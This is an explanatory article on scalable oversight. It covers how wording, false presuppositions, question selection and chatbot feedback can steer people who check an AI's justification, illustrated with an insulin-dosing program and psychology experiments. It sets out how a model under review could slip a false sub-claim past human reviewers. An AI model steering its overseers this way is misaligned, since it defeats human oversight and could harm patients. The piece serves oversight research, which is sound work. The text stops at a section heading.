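# Leading questions in AI oversight: how the wording of model-written verification questions can steer human answers

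## What are model-generated verification questions, and who can word them?

A verification question is a small question that overseers ask a person to help check one step of an AI system's justification for a claim. It is model-generated when an AI model writes it. Such questions come from research on scalable oversight, which Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) defines as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. According to *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), the field's methods aim to reduce a hard problem to easier ones on which human judgment is reliable. Whoever words the easier problems has some influence over the answers, and in some oversight schemes the writer is an AI model, possibly the one under review.

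Overseers ask small questions because the whole work is too large or too difficult for a person to judge. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of a language model that drafts a legal contract. Every passage matters, since misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, but no developer can afford to have an expert read an entire contract for one piece of training feedback. Work can also be too difficult to judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) points out that people can judge some feats they could not perform, such as a robot's backflip, but other answers contain flaws too subtle for an unaided person to find.

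People who can't judge a whole answer may still be able to answer a narrow question about one step. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study in which one language model interrogates another, treats step-by-step checking as far less demanding than judging the whole answer. The evidence that this holds for people is mixed. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, cite 2020 experiments by Saunders and colleagues in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their judgments of single steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

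### The question-and-answer loop

Suppose an AI system, the model under scrutiny, has written a program that sets insulin doses for people with diabetes, and it claims that the program is safe. Its justification draws on thousands of lines of code and test logs, and it rests on ten sub-claims, smaller statements that a reviewer can check one at a time. One is that the program never exceeds a maximum daily dose, and another is that the tests included patients with kidney disease. The kidneys help clear insulin from the blood, so a dose that suits most patients can push blood sugar dangerously low in someone whose kidneys are failing. In this example, the tests included no patients with kidney disease, but the other nine sub-claims are true.

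Someone then turns each sub-claim into a question. A person answers it, usually with a small extract of the evidence to consult, such as the list of test patients. Brown-Cohen and colleagues model human judgment as an oracle, a computer science term for something that answers queries without showing how it reached the answers. The human oracle is the person or pool of people whose answers an oversight protocol treats as its source of judgment. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' scheme, only the verifier's queries go to real human raters. The AI models rely on their own predictions of what a rater would answer, and a model that can predict the answer to a question may also be able to predict how different wording would change it.

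A rule then combines the answers. In the protocol of Zhang and colleagues, a single failed check means rejection, and acceptance requires the passed checks to add up to a threshold that the reviewer set beforehand. The insulin program needs a similarly strict rule because the claim that it is safe depends on all ten sub-claims. A truthful "no" on kidney disease means the claim is rejected, but if a mistaken "yes" brings the number of passed checks to ten, the program is released to patients.

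Developers can also use the verdict to train the model, rewarding it when its claim passes and penalising it when the claim fails. A mistaken "yes" then reinforces a flawed justification. The effect can outlast the review. In the scheme of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, people give feedback only during training, and afterwards users trust a model's output unless a second model points out a flaw.

### Debate and iterated amplification

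In debate, two AI models argue opposite sides and a human judges a small disputed part. Irving and colleagues describe a zero-sum game in which both models see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements until a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. In their example about choosing a holiday, one model proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The person judges only this last disputed point and does not have to compare every destination. In the insulin case, an opposing model would object that the tests left out kidney patients, and the person would check the list. Debate depends on lies being harder to tell than to refute, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question.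 AISI notes that in OpenAI's early human studies, dishonest debaters could win by using ambiguous language. Researchers have since proved formal guarantees for some versions of debate, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examines debate as a source of training rewards when the judge is weaker than the model.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes iterated amplification, in which a person splits a hard question into subquestions, gives each one to a copy of the current model, and assembles a final answer from the replies. The model then learns to produce the assembled answer on its own, so in the next round the person has better copies to work with and can take on a harder question. The subquestions go from the person to the model, the opposite direction from a verification question, but a model can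 also learn to write them. To save human effort, Christiano and colleagues train a second model to imitate the person's choice of subquestions, and they suggest that a very sophisticated system might take over identifying useful ones. Their experiments used a hand-coded algorithm in place of the person, on toy problems such as finding the distance between two points in a network, so they provide no evidence on how people respond to wording.

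### Who writes the question

The question author is whoever decides the final wording that the person reads. If a model drafts a question and a reviewer rewrites it, the reviewer is the author.

The model being checked is the best-informed candidate, because it has the code and the test logs and may have detected that the kidney patients are missing. But its training may reward it when people accept the claim. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested this arrangement by having 106 freelancers judge 48 two-choice questions on law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. Each question came with an answer from gpt-4-0613, a 2023 OpenAI model whose answers were right 75% of the time. One group also received verification questions written by the same model. Everyone then spent about 20 minutes on web research. Final accuracy was 73% with the verification questions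 and 74% without them, a difference well within chance. Experts judged only about 40% of the verification questions likely to guide a non-expert's research productively. In both groups, the research left people more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong.

That result is evidence against the questions' usefulness more than against their phrasing. Recchia and colleagues did not compare different wordings of the same question, and most of the questions in their printed example are plainly worded, such as one asking for the exact translation of a Lojban word. But the model ranked its questions from high to low priority, which gave it some influence over where people looked first.

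An opposing model may see the same material, but it benefits if the claim is rejected. It is therefore likely to ask the kidney question, and just as likely to use wording that leads people towards "no". Even if the developers had tested the program properly on kidney patients, the question "Isn't the kidney-disease group too small to prove anything?" could still lead a person to reject it.

A helper model assists the person and, at least by design, has no side in the dispute. AISI assumes that such assistants are less expert than the model under scrutiny. Overseers may choose a trusted weaker model as the helper, meaning a less capable model that they have better reason to believe is not working against them. The drawback is that a weaker model has less knowledge to draw on when writing questions. For example, a helper that does not connect kidneys with insulin will not write a question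 about kidneys.

People can also write the questions. Zhang and colleagues describe a conference organizer who doubts an AI-made schedule. The organizer lists every requirement before the dialogue begins, so nothing the model says can change the list, and then checks requirements chosen at random. This works because the requirements follow mechanically from the schedule. Each session has to fit its room and its speakers, and no speaker can be in two places at once. There is no such list for insulin safety, and a reviewer without medical training may never think to ask about the kidneys.

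It is also unclear whether people question a model well. In the 2022 Anthropic experiment, people who chatted freely with an unreliable assistant did better than the assistant alone and better than they did unaided. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who went beyond a single exchange were less likely to be right. They suggest that part of the gain may have come from people answering what they already knew and deferring to the model on the rest.

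### Phrasing, presupposition and selection

A neutral question in the insulin case would be "Do the tests include patients with kidney disease?" The person checks the list of test patients, finds none with kidney disease, and answers "no". An author who prefers a "yes" has three ways to get one, or at least to avoid the "no".

A leading question is one whose wording makes one answer more likely, whatever the facts are. "The tests include patients with kidney disease, don't they?" has the same correct answer as the neutral "Do the tests include patients with kidney disease?" But it begins with a statement and ends by inviting the reader to agree, though a careful reader can still say no.

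A presupposition is something a question assumes, and both a yes and a no accept it. For example, "Is the kidney-disease test group large enough?" presupposes that the group exists. If the developers never had one, a "yes" still passes the sub-claim, and a "no" is hardly better because it implies that they should enlarge a group that doesn't exist. To report the truth, the person has to reject the question itself, which a yes-or-no form doesn't allow.

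Selection means choosing which questions to ask. An author who drops the kidney question and asks the other nine will get nine correct "yes" answers, and a reviewer who later reads the record will find no sentence to object to.

Rules against lying cover some of these methods better than others. The version with "don't they?" contains a false statement that a checker could catch, while the question about group size only implies one, and the missing question leaves nothing to check. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) make a related point about debaters in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*. Even when the rules keep debaters' reports accurate and the verdict is right, debaters may still choose which true claims to present, how to frame them and in what order. The paper's formal model measures the hidden information that a debater can pass to the judge in the process, so it supports treating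 framing separately from lying but doesn't estimate how far framing moves a verdict.

A formula from Zhang and colleagues helps to locate the damage. The chance that a false claim passes one check is at most

1 − c(1 − q),

where q is an upper limit on the chance that it would pass if the person carried out the check perfectly, and c is a lower limit on the chance that the person carries it out correctly. Suppose a reviewer draws one of the ten insulin sub-claims at random. Only one is false, so q is 0.9, and with a faultless reviewer the bound is also 0.9. If a leading phrase or a false presupposition brings c down to 0.6 (an invented figure), the bound rises to 0.94. The rise looks small only because a single draw seldom lands on the kidney question. A faultless reviewer who asks all ten always catches the gap, whereas one who errs on the kidney question four times in ten can miss it that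 often. Selection works on q instead. With the kidney question off the list, q is 1, the bound is 1, and no amount of care on the reviewer's part helps. The protocol of Zhang and colleagues leaves the choice of checks to the person, so they do not themselves apply the formula to a model's wording.

### Deliberate steering and accidental leading

An author can write any of these questions without bad intent. Someone who misread the test log could ask about the size of the kidney group in good faith, and tag endings such as "don't they?" are common in the English that language models learn from. Steering is deliberate when the author chooses a wording because it is likely to get the answer they want.

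*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a case between accident and design in AI-written safety research. A model may have no hidden plan, but training on human approval favours work that looks right to reviewers, so the remaining errors are concentrated where reviewers are least likely to catch them. The paper makes this argument about research outputs and does not test verification questions, though the same pressure could affect any text that a person reads before giving approval.

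Whatever its origin, a leading question spoils the verdict in the same way, because the rule that combines the answers uses a "yes" regardless of whether the patient list or the wording produced it. But accidental and steered wording differ in where they do harm. Accidental leads are scattered across the questions, so some favour "yes" on sub-claims that are true anyway, and some favour "no" and hold back a safe program. Steering, whether intended by an author or instilled by training, would tend to concentrate on the false sub-claim, where one wrong answer decides the outcome.

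Scattered human errors are easier to correct than errors caused by a question's wording. In *How to Avoid Debate*, which studies how to check a single untrusted model without an opponent, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) suggest rephrasing a question, or asking several people and taking the majority answer, so that a few human mistakes do not change the result. A majority vote helps less when everyone reads the same leading question. A question ending in "don't they?" pushes all of them toward the same answer, and if a yes-or-no question asks about the size of a nonexistent group, none of them can say that the group does not exist. Rephrasing is more likely to help, provided that whoever wrote the leading version does not also write the alternatives.

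## How much does wording change what people answer?

A wording effect is the difference in answers, in percentage points, between two wordings of a question about the same fact. In two of the best-known experiments on the subject, it was 18 points and 50 points. Neither experiment involved a person checking a document, and the size of a wording effect depends on how much information the respondent has besides the question. Someone reviewing AI work may have a list that gives the answer, or may have to make a difficult judgment with little help.

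### Half-remembered facts

Loftus and Palmer (1974), in *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, tested whether a single verb in a question can change what witnesses report. They showed 45 students seven short films of traffic accidents and asked after each one how fast the cars were going when they "hit" each other, using a different verb for each of five groups of nine students. The average estimate was 40.8 miles per hour with "smashed", 39.3 with "collided", 38.1 with "bumped", 34.0 with "hit" and 31.8 with "contacted".

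The students had little idea of the real speeds. Four of the films showed staged crashes at known speeds, and the average estimate was 37.7 miles per hour for a crash at 20, but 36.1 for one of the two crashes at 40. Because what the students had seen hardly constrained their answers, the verb in the question could easily influence them.

In a second experiment, 150 students watched a film with a four-second crash. Fifty then answered the speed question worded with "smashed", fifty answered it worded with "hit", and fifty weren't asked about speed. A week later, all of them answered the question "Did you see any broken glass?" The film showed none, but 16 of the "smashed" group said yes, compared with 7 of the "hit" group and 6 of the group not asked about speed. The difference between "smashed" and "hit" is 18 percentage points, but the groups were small, so the 95% confidence interval runs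 from about 2 to 34. Most of the "smashed" group, 34 out of 50, still answered correctly.

Everyone read the same question about glass, so the difference came from a verb they had read a week earlier. In oversight, one leading question might therefore affect the answers to later, well-worded ones. For example, a reviewer who has just answered a question about the insulin program's "extensive" testing might be more likely to say yes to a neutral question about kidney patients.

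### Choices with no correct answer

The 50-point effect comes from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981). Students imagined a disease that would kill 600 people and chose between two programs. One group of 152 read that the first program would save 200 people, while the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first program. Another group of 155 read about the same programs in terms of deaths. They were told that 400 people would die under the first program, while the second had a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the first program.

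Tversky and Kahneman explain the reversal with prospect theory, their account of how people make risky choices. People judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some starting point, and each further life saved or lost adds less than the one before. If v is the value that a person places on an outcome, then

v(200) > ⅓ v(600) and v(−400) < ⅔ v(−600).

The first inequality means that saving 200 people for certain is worth more than a third as much as saving 600, so the certain option looks better than the gamble. The second means that 400 certain deaths feel more than two-thirds as bad as 600 deaths, so the gamble looks better. The theory also adjusts the probabilities, but the reversal comes from the wording, which sets the starting point. Readers compare the outcomes with everyone dying when the options say "saved", and with everyone living when they say "die".

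The effect also appears outside those classrooms. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating variation in replicability*, repeated the disease problem and other psychology experiments with 6,344 people in 36 samples, 11 of them outside the United States. Ten of the thirteen effects they tested replicated consistently, including this one. The size of the effects differed little between laboratory and online participants, or between the United States and other countries. This is strong evidence that the effect exists and is widespread, but 50 points may not be its typical size, because that figure comes from one pair of student groups.

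The disease problem asks for a preference and has no correct answer. Some verification questions are similar. Suppose the insulin program keeps 97% of simulated patients within a safe range of blood sugar. A reviewer deciding whether that is acceptable might respond differently to "3% leave the safe range", even though the test result is the same. Results about preferences apply less well to questions that have a correct answer, such as whether the patient list contains anyone with kidney disease.

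Majority voting can make a large wording effect larger. If five people answered the disease problem independently at the rates that Tversky and Kahneman found, a majority would choose the certain option 86% of the time with "saved" and 7% with "die", so the gap would grow from 50 points to 79. A majority vote would help with the broken-glass question, because most people in both groups answered correctly. A majority of five would be wrong about 2% of the time after "hit", compared with 14% for one person, and about 19% of the time after "smashed", compared with 32%. The vote would therefore remove most of the error after "hit" but less than half of the error after "smashed".

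### Answer options, numbers and order

The answer options can also influence what people report. Klein and colleagues repeated a 1985 experiment by Norbert Schwarz and colleagues, who asked people how much television they watched each day. Some people chose from a list that ran from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours", and others from one that ran from "up to two and a half hours" to "more than four and a half ...". Fewer people reported watching more than two and a half hours when they had the first list. Schwarz and colleagues explained that people use the list to work out what counts as a low or high amount, and place themselves accordingly. This effect was also among the ten that Klein and colleagues replicated.

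Verification questions often come with a fixed list of answers. Suppose a reviewer has to say how many unexplained dose warnings appear in the insulin program's test log, and the options run from "0 to 2" up to "more than 8". A reviewer who counts the warnings will get the same total whatever the options are, but one who skims thousands of lines and estimates may take the middle of the list as a hint. An author who wants a low estimate can therefore offer mostly low numbers without writing anything false.

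Other experiments in the project tested whether numbers and question order affect answers. People who first saw a figure that was clearly too high or too low gave estimates closer to that figure, for instance when estimating the height of Mount Everest. Americans were also more willing to admit communist reporters to their country if they had first answered whether communist countries should admit American ones. Klein and colleagues replaced the communist countries with North Korea for their American participants, and both effects replicated. A reviewer who checks every question for loaded words could still miss these effects, because each question may be unobjectionable when read alone.

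### Why wording moves answers

One explanation is that people treat a question as evidence of what the asker knows. Loftus and Palmer argue that an experimenter who asks how fast the cars were going when they "smashed" is also telling the student that the cars smashed. In the television experiment, people may likewise assume that whoever wrote the options knew how much most people watch. This assumption is usually sensible. In oversight, however, it is likely to be strongest when the question was written by the model under scrutiny, which is well informed but may not be impartial.

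People may also interpret a vague word differently depending on the rest of the question. "Contacted" and "smashed" can describe the same collision, but they suggest different ones. In the disease problem, the statement that 200 people will be saved does not mention the other 400, so a reader could take it to mean that at least 200 will survive. In a 2001 experiment, Druckman stated both outcomes, "200 people will be saved and 400 people will die", and the framing effect disappeared. The experiment doesn't establish whether the fuller wording worked by removing the ambiguity or by presenting the gain and the loss together. In either case, the remedy for an oversight protocol would be to state both sides of a figure.

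A third possibility is that a question affects what people recall. "Smashed" may bring to mind a violent crash, where people would expect broken glass. Loftus and Palmer suggest that witnesses merge what they saw with what they learn afterwards and cannot later separate the two. They checked whether the verb made glass seem more likely only because it raised the speed estimates. Among students who gave similar speeds, those who had read "smashed" were still more likely to report glass, by about 12 percentage points on average.

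Loftus and Palmer also considered a simpler explanation for the speed estimates, that the verb affects the answer without changing the memory. A student who can't decide between 30 and 40 miles per hour may choose the higher figure after reading "smashed". If so, a neutral question asked later should get an unbiased answer. If the verb does change the memory, asking again will not correct it, although a reviewer who still has the original document can reread it.

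### When wording matters less

Under all three explanations, wording matters less when people already know the answer. A witness who had read the speedometer would have no reason to choose between 30 and 40. Wording can still affect people who know the subject but not the answer. Tversky and Kahneman report the same reversal between gains and losses among physicians. An endocrinologist may be hard to mislead about whether kidney disease affects insulin and still be swayed by how a question describes an acceptable error rate.

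Direct experience can also reduce the effect of wording. People tend to rate a product higher when its label gives the favourable half of a figure, such as "80% lean" instead of "20% fat" for ground beef. According to 2023 research by Poor and Isaac, this effect shrinks or disappears when people can also try the product. Looking at the list of test patients may similarly help a reviewer, though tasting food is a much simpler check than reading a test log.

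Offering real money does not seem to reliably prevent wording from affecting people's choices. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, 150 people were told to look at two choices before making either. The first was between a certain gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000. The second was between a certain loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. 73% took the certain gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% chose the opposite pair, which gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, and so is better either way. When 86 other people saw the two combinations written out, all of them chose the better one. A version of the original problem with real payoffs produced much the same mistakes.

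That experiment suggests that when a decision is split into small questions, people can give answers that each seem reasonable but form a combination they would reject if they saw it whole. The danger is greatest when the questions involve trade-offs, such as how much risk to accept in one group of patients in return for better control in another. It does not arise in the same way for separate facts, such as whether the program has a maximum dose and whether the patient list includes people with kidney disease.

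Requiring people to give reasons may not be enough to keep them from trusting an AI's wrong answers. In the second wave of their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues required a short explanation for every answer and paid $15 for each correct one. Participants still became more confident in the model's wrong answers after doing research. Giving reasons might still weaken the effect of a leading question, since a person who must explain a "yes" has to find something to base it on, but the experiment did not test explanations separately.

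### From witnesses to reviewers

A reviewer with the insulin program's patient list can read it as often as necessary, whereas a witness cannot watch the accident again and someone answering the disease problem has nothing to look up. If the list is short and states each patient's condition plainly, even "The tests include patients with kidney disease, don't they?" should do little to mislead a reviewer who reads the list. The figures of 18 and 50 points are probably far too high as predictions for that case.

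Reviewers become more like witnesses as the evidence gets harder to use. A reviewer with 400 pages of logs will probably search them selectively and then answer partly from memory. A reviewer who does not know that "nephropathy" means kidney disease might read the right line without understanding it. And when a question asks whether testing was "adequate", the document can show what testing was done, but the reviewer has to decide what counts as adequate. In each case, the reviewer can't get the whole answer from the evidence and may rely partly on the wording of the question.

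The experiments by Recchia and colleagues involved gaps of this kind, because few participants could have known the answers to the specialist questions beforehand. In the main experiment, the model-written verification questions did not improve overall accuracy. In the first wave of 67 people, those who saw the verification questions scored 72%, compared with 74% for those who did not. The difference disappeared in the second wave of 39 people, after the researchers added the bonus and changed the instructions. Another ten people, who saw no AI answer and only searched the web, scored 73%.

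Accuracy scores were similar with and without the verification questions, but the questions affected people's confidence in the model's answers. When the model was right, people with the questions moved towards its answer less than people without them, yet they moved towards it just as much when it was wrong.

Recchia and colleagues attribute the growing confidence in wrong answers to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour information that supports existing beliefs. Participants knew the model was right most of the time, and many became more confident when their research turned up nothing against its answer. One participant who accepted a wrong answer reported finding "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI".

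Some of this is reasonable. Suppose that a model is right 75% of the time and that a web search exposes 40% of its errors (an invented figure) but never casts doubt on a correct answer. Someone who finds no problem should then become about 83% confident in the answer, whether or not it is right. But searches that expose errors should reduce confidence to zero, so average confidence in the wrong answers should fall from 75% to 50%, whereas in the experiment it rose. Bias is a plausible explanation, though the model gave only 12 wrong answers, and some may have been on points where misleading web pages were easier to find than accurate ones.

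An earlier experiment by Recchia and colleagues suggests that showing people arguments for both answers can help. They had 192 people each answer four difficult two-choice questions after chatting with gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, an older OpenAI model that was right 75% of the time when asked directly. Half of the participants first read arguments that the model had written for both answers, and they moved less towards the model's own answer. With the average shift, someone who started at 50% confidence in that answer would end at about 74%, compared with 83% without the arguments. Participants who read the arguments were also more accurate on the questions that the model got wrong, although the researchers had not planned that analysis.

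The arguments did not clearly improve overall accuracy, which was 73% with them and 69% without, a difference that could be due to chance. Neither group was more accurate than the model alone. The people who read both arguments also gave less accurate probabilities overall, because deferring to a model that is right three times out of four usually works. In oversight, unlike in a quiz of this kind, one missed error can matter more than several unnecessary doubts. If the insulin reviewers lose some confidence in the nine true sub-claims but notice that the tests left out kidney patients, they have done better than reviewers who trust all ten.

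Recchia and colleagues say there is little empirical work on cognitive biases in scalable oversight, and their own results can't show by how many percentage points wording changes answers. To measure that, researchers would have to give randomly chosen groups the same patient list and sub-claim, and change only the wording of the question. The older experiments suggest that we should expect a large effect with long documents, unfamiliar subjects and questions that call for judgment, especially if reviewers believe that the question's author knows more than they do.

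## Do people notice false assumptions built into a question?

People often overlook a false assumption in a question, even when they know the fact that contradicts it. Most people who hear "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" answer "two", although they know the ark was Noah's. A false assumption can leave a yes-or-no form with no right answer on it, whereas a loaded word such as "smashed" makes one answer more tempting but leaves the right answer available.

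### What a question takes for granted

Loftus (1975), in *Leading Questions and the Eyewitness Report*, defines a presupposition as "a condition that must hold in order for the question to be contextually appropriate". A yes-or-no question can be tested for presuppositions by writing out both answers as full sentences and checking what both imply. "Is the kidney-disease group large enough?" presupposes that there is such a group, because "The kidney-disease group is large enough" and "The kidney-disease group is not large enough" both imply it. "Do the tests include patients with kidney disease?" does not presuppose that there are such patients in the tests, because answering no denies it.

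If A stands for the yes answer, the question presupposes P when

A implies P, and not-A implies P.

So if P is false, neither A nor not-A is true, which is why someone can't report that the kidney-disease group is missing by answering "yes" or "no". For questions that begin with "how" or "why", the test is the same, except that P has to follow from every possible answer.

Linguists call the words that create presuppositions triggers. Some common ones, with questions about the insulin program, are:

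| Trigger | Question | What every answer leaves standing |
|---|---|---|
| "The" with a noun (a definite description) | Is the kidney-disease group large enough? | There is a kidney-disease group. |
| "Stop" and similar verbs | Has the program stopped exceeding the maximum dose? | It used to exceed the maximum. |
| "Why" | Why did the kidney specialist approve the doses? | A kidney specialist approved them. |
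| Comparatives | Is Dr Shah a more experienced kidney specialist than Dr Lee? | Dr Lee is a kidney specialist. |
| "How" with a one-sided adjective | How rare were the overdoses? | Overdoses were rare. |

The question with "stopped" would suit an opposing model, because even someone who answers "yes" accepts that the program used to be dangerous. The other questions mostly favour the developers.

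Changing one word in a question can affect the answers. Loftus describes an earlier experiment in which 100 students watched a film of a car accident. Some then read questions such as "Did you see a broken headlight?" and others read "Did you see the broken headlight?" Those who read "the" were more likely to say they had seen the object, whether or not it was in the film. In a 1973 experiment by Harris, people guessed that a basketball player was 79 inches tall on average when asked how tall he was, and 69 inches when asked how short he was.

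Most presuppositions are true, and nobody could ask a short question without them. For example, "Is the patient list up to date?" presupposes that a patient list exists, and the reviewer is holding it. The difficulty is telling false presuppositions from true ones like this.

### Objects that were never there

In an experiment from her 1975 paper, Loftus showed 150 students a short video of a car accident. The video contained no barn, but she asked half of the students how fast a white sports car was going "when it passed the barn" on a country road. She asked the other half the same question without mentioning a barn. A week later, 13 of the 75 students in the first group (17.3%) said they had seen a barn, compared with 2 of the 75 in the second (2.7%).

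Mentioning a barn might have been enough to cause this, even without presupposing one. Loftus showed another 150 people a film shot from inside a car that hits a baby carriage. She asked one group questions that presupposed five things missing from the film. For example, she asked whether they had seen "the children getting on the school bus". She asked a second group about the same things directly, such as whether they had seen a school bus, and didn't ask a third group about them at all. A week later, she asked everyone the direct questions. On average, 29.2% of the first group said yes to the missing items, compared with 15.6% of the second and 8.4% of the third. The difference between the second and third groups could be chance, so most of the effect came from presupposing the object rather than mentioning it.

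False numbers in a question also changed what people remembered. Forty students watched eight demonstrators disrupt a class, then answered a question about the leader of either "the four demonstrators" or "the twelve demonstrators". A week later, students asked about four remembered 6.4 demonstrators on average, and those asked about twelve remembered 8.9.

These experiments measured what people remembered afterwards, not how many students noticed the false barn when they read about it. Loftus had deliberately surrounded the school-bus questions with 40 others to make noticing less likely. Like the broken-glass result, these findings apply best to long reviews, where a person answers later questions partly from memory. *The history of an idea* (Loftus, Sutton and colleagues, 2025) reviews fifty years of such research and reports that people accept false details more readily once their memory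 of the event has faded, partly because they are worse at detecting the mismatch. In a 1996 experiment by Mitchell and Zaragoza, people who met a false detail three times were more likely to accept it than people who met it once. An author who refers to "the kidney-disease group" in several questions repeats the false detail in much the same way.

### The Moses illusion

The Moses question comes from a 1981 paper by Erickson and Mattson. They warned participants that some questions might be unanswerable. Even when participants knew the correct facts, they still gave answers such as "two" to 52.3% of the distorted questions. The false name has to be similar to the right one. The illusion disappeared when Erickson and Mattson replaced Moses with Nixon.

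*Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) tested whether lack of knowledge or lack of effort could explain these errors. In one experiment, 200 Americans answered 40 multiple-choice questions online, half of which contained a false detail. Every question offered the choice "This question can't be answered in this form." Participants answered the distorted questions as if nothing were wrong 52.6% of the time. Afterwards, they answered open questions about the same facts, such as which biblical figure took the animals onto the ark. Counting only the facts that a participant knew, the error rate was still 52%.

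Paying people for accuracy made little difference. In two further experiments with 613 students in Germany, some could earn up to €12 for correct answers and lost money for wrong ones. They fell for 39% of the distorted questions, compared with 45% among students without this incentive. They didn't give more correct answers overall, because they mainly chose "don't know" more often.

Speckmann and Unkelbach favour an explanation called partial matching, in which people only roughly compare a question with what they remember. A question about an ark, pairs of animals and a biblical figure fits well enough to bring up the answer "two". If this is right, reviewers are most likely to miss false presuppositions that are close to the truth. For example, if the insulin tests included a group with liver disease, a reviewer who has just read about it may accept a question about "the kidney-disease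 group" more easily than one about "the astronaut group".

Quiz participants already know the fact that should alert them to the false assumption, while a reviewer may not know whether the developers tested kidney patients. But a reviewer asked whether the kidney-disease group is large enough will probably look for it in the patient list and, if the list is short, notice that it isn't there. The reviewer is more likely to miss the false assumption if the question is "Did the program perform well in the kidney-disease group?" and the test report gives only one overall result, because the reviewer could mistake that result for the answer without ever looking for the group.

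People can become more suspicious of questions, but this can also make them worse at answering sound ones. Song and Schwarz, in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, found that a hard-to-read font reduced errors on distorted questions but also reduced correct answers to undistorted ones.

### A chatbot that affirms the answers

An AI system that asks questions can also respond to the answers. Chan, Pataranutaporn, Loftus and colleagues measured how such responses affect false memories in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024). They showed 200 people a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security video of an armed robbery and randomly assigned them to four groups of 50. A control group answered no questions at this stage. The second group filled in a survey of 25 yes-or-no questions, five of them misleading. The third answered the same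 questions from a scripted chatbot, and the fourth answered them from a chatbot that used GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model, to comment on each answer.

The misleading questions contained false assumptions. One asked whether there was a security camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", though they had arrived on foot. Another mentioned "the robber with the tattoo", though no robber had one. After a short break, everyone answered 25 follow-up questions about the video on a seven-point scale from "definitely no" to "definitely yes". One of these asked whether they had seen the robbers arrive by car. Chan and colleagues counted a false memory each time someone answered on the "yes" side of the scale for one of the five false details. The figures below are the average share of those five details that people falsely remembered, not the share of people who had a false memory.

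| Group | Same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Generative chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The survey, which involved no AI, produced twice the control group's figure. Putting the same questions into a scripted chat window added five points, which could be chance. The generative chatbot added a further 9.6 points, a narrowly significant difference (p = 0.04). People in the generative group were about twice as confident in their false memories as the control group. After a week, only the difference between these two groups was still statistically significant.

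The researchers wrote all 25 questions themselves and instructed GPT-4 to tell people who accepted a false detail that their answers matched the evidence. The extra 9.6 points therefore measure the effect of this feedback, and the study does not estimate how misleading a model's own questions would be. GPT-4 also challenged people who denied a false detail. When one participant said they weren't sure there was a robber with a tattoo, the chatbot answered that this did not match its records and that the tattoo might have been hard to see. The participant later reported having seen the tattoo, despite having noticed the false presupposition earlier.

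For oversight, the result is a reason to stop whoever writes the questions from commenting on the answers, regardless of any limits on the questions. If a reviewer answers "yes" and the model replies "That matches the test log", the reply could strengthen a mistake in the same way, although a reviewer with the log could check the claim.

### How models come to write false presuppositions

A model can build a false assumption into a question without trying to steer anyone, just by turning a statement into a question. The statement "The program performed well in the kidney-disease group" makes at least two claims, that the group exists and that the results were good. The natural question, "How well did the program perform in the kidney-disease group?", is about the results and assumes that the group exists.

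Roy Dipta and Ferraro (2025), in *If We May De-Presuppose*, found false assumptions in questions that language models wrote to check claims. Their example is the claim that a Bollywood film won an Oscar in 1928. A model might turn it into "Which Bollywood movie has won the Oscar in 1928?", which presupposes that a Bollywood film won and that the Oscars were held that year, though the first Oscars were in 1929. The researchers noticed such questions while reading the models' output, but they don't report how common the questions were.

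Overseers could ask another model to look for false presuppositions before a person sees the questions, but many models would miss them. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) turned about 13,000 claims into queries that ranged from neutral questions to demands for an article supporting the claim. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, failed to challenge 26–42% of the false claims, and 37–70% when the queries were most forceful. Some of those failures may have come from following a request for supporting text rather than from overlooking an assumption. The models tested date from 2025.

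Models that check each presupposition separately catch far more false ones but also reject many true ones. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) measured this in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, using questions with known presuppositions. On simple factual questions, Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, identified 94% of the false presuppositions with web search and accepted 76% of the true ones. On questions about cancer, it identified 96% of the false ones but accepted only 31% of the true ones. Wang and colleagues found that the models tend to reject presuppositions they cannot prove.

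In their sample of 100 real queries to chatbots, about 13 contained a false presupposition. If 13 of every 100 presuppositions in a review were also false, a checker with the first pair of scores would flag about 33 of them, of which 12 would be false. With the cancer scores, it would flag about 72 to find the same 12. So many false alarms would be a serious fault in a chatbot, which would keep correcting users who had made no mistake. They do less harm in oversight, because each one only gives the reviewer one more question to answer. However, the scores come from questions that nobody had designed to get past the checker, and a model trying to mislead reviewers might get more false presuppositions past it.

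### Asking about the presupposition first

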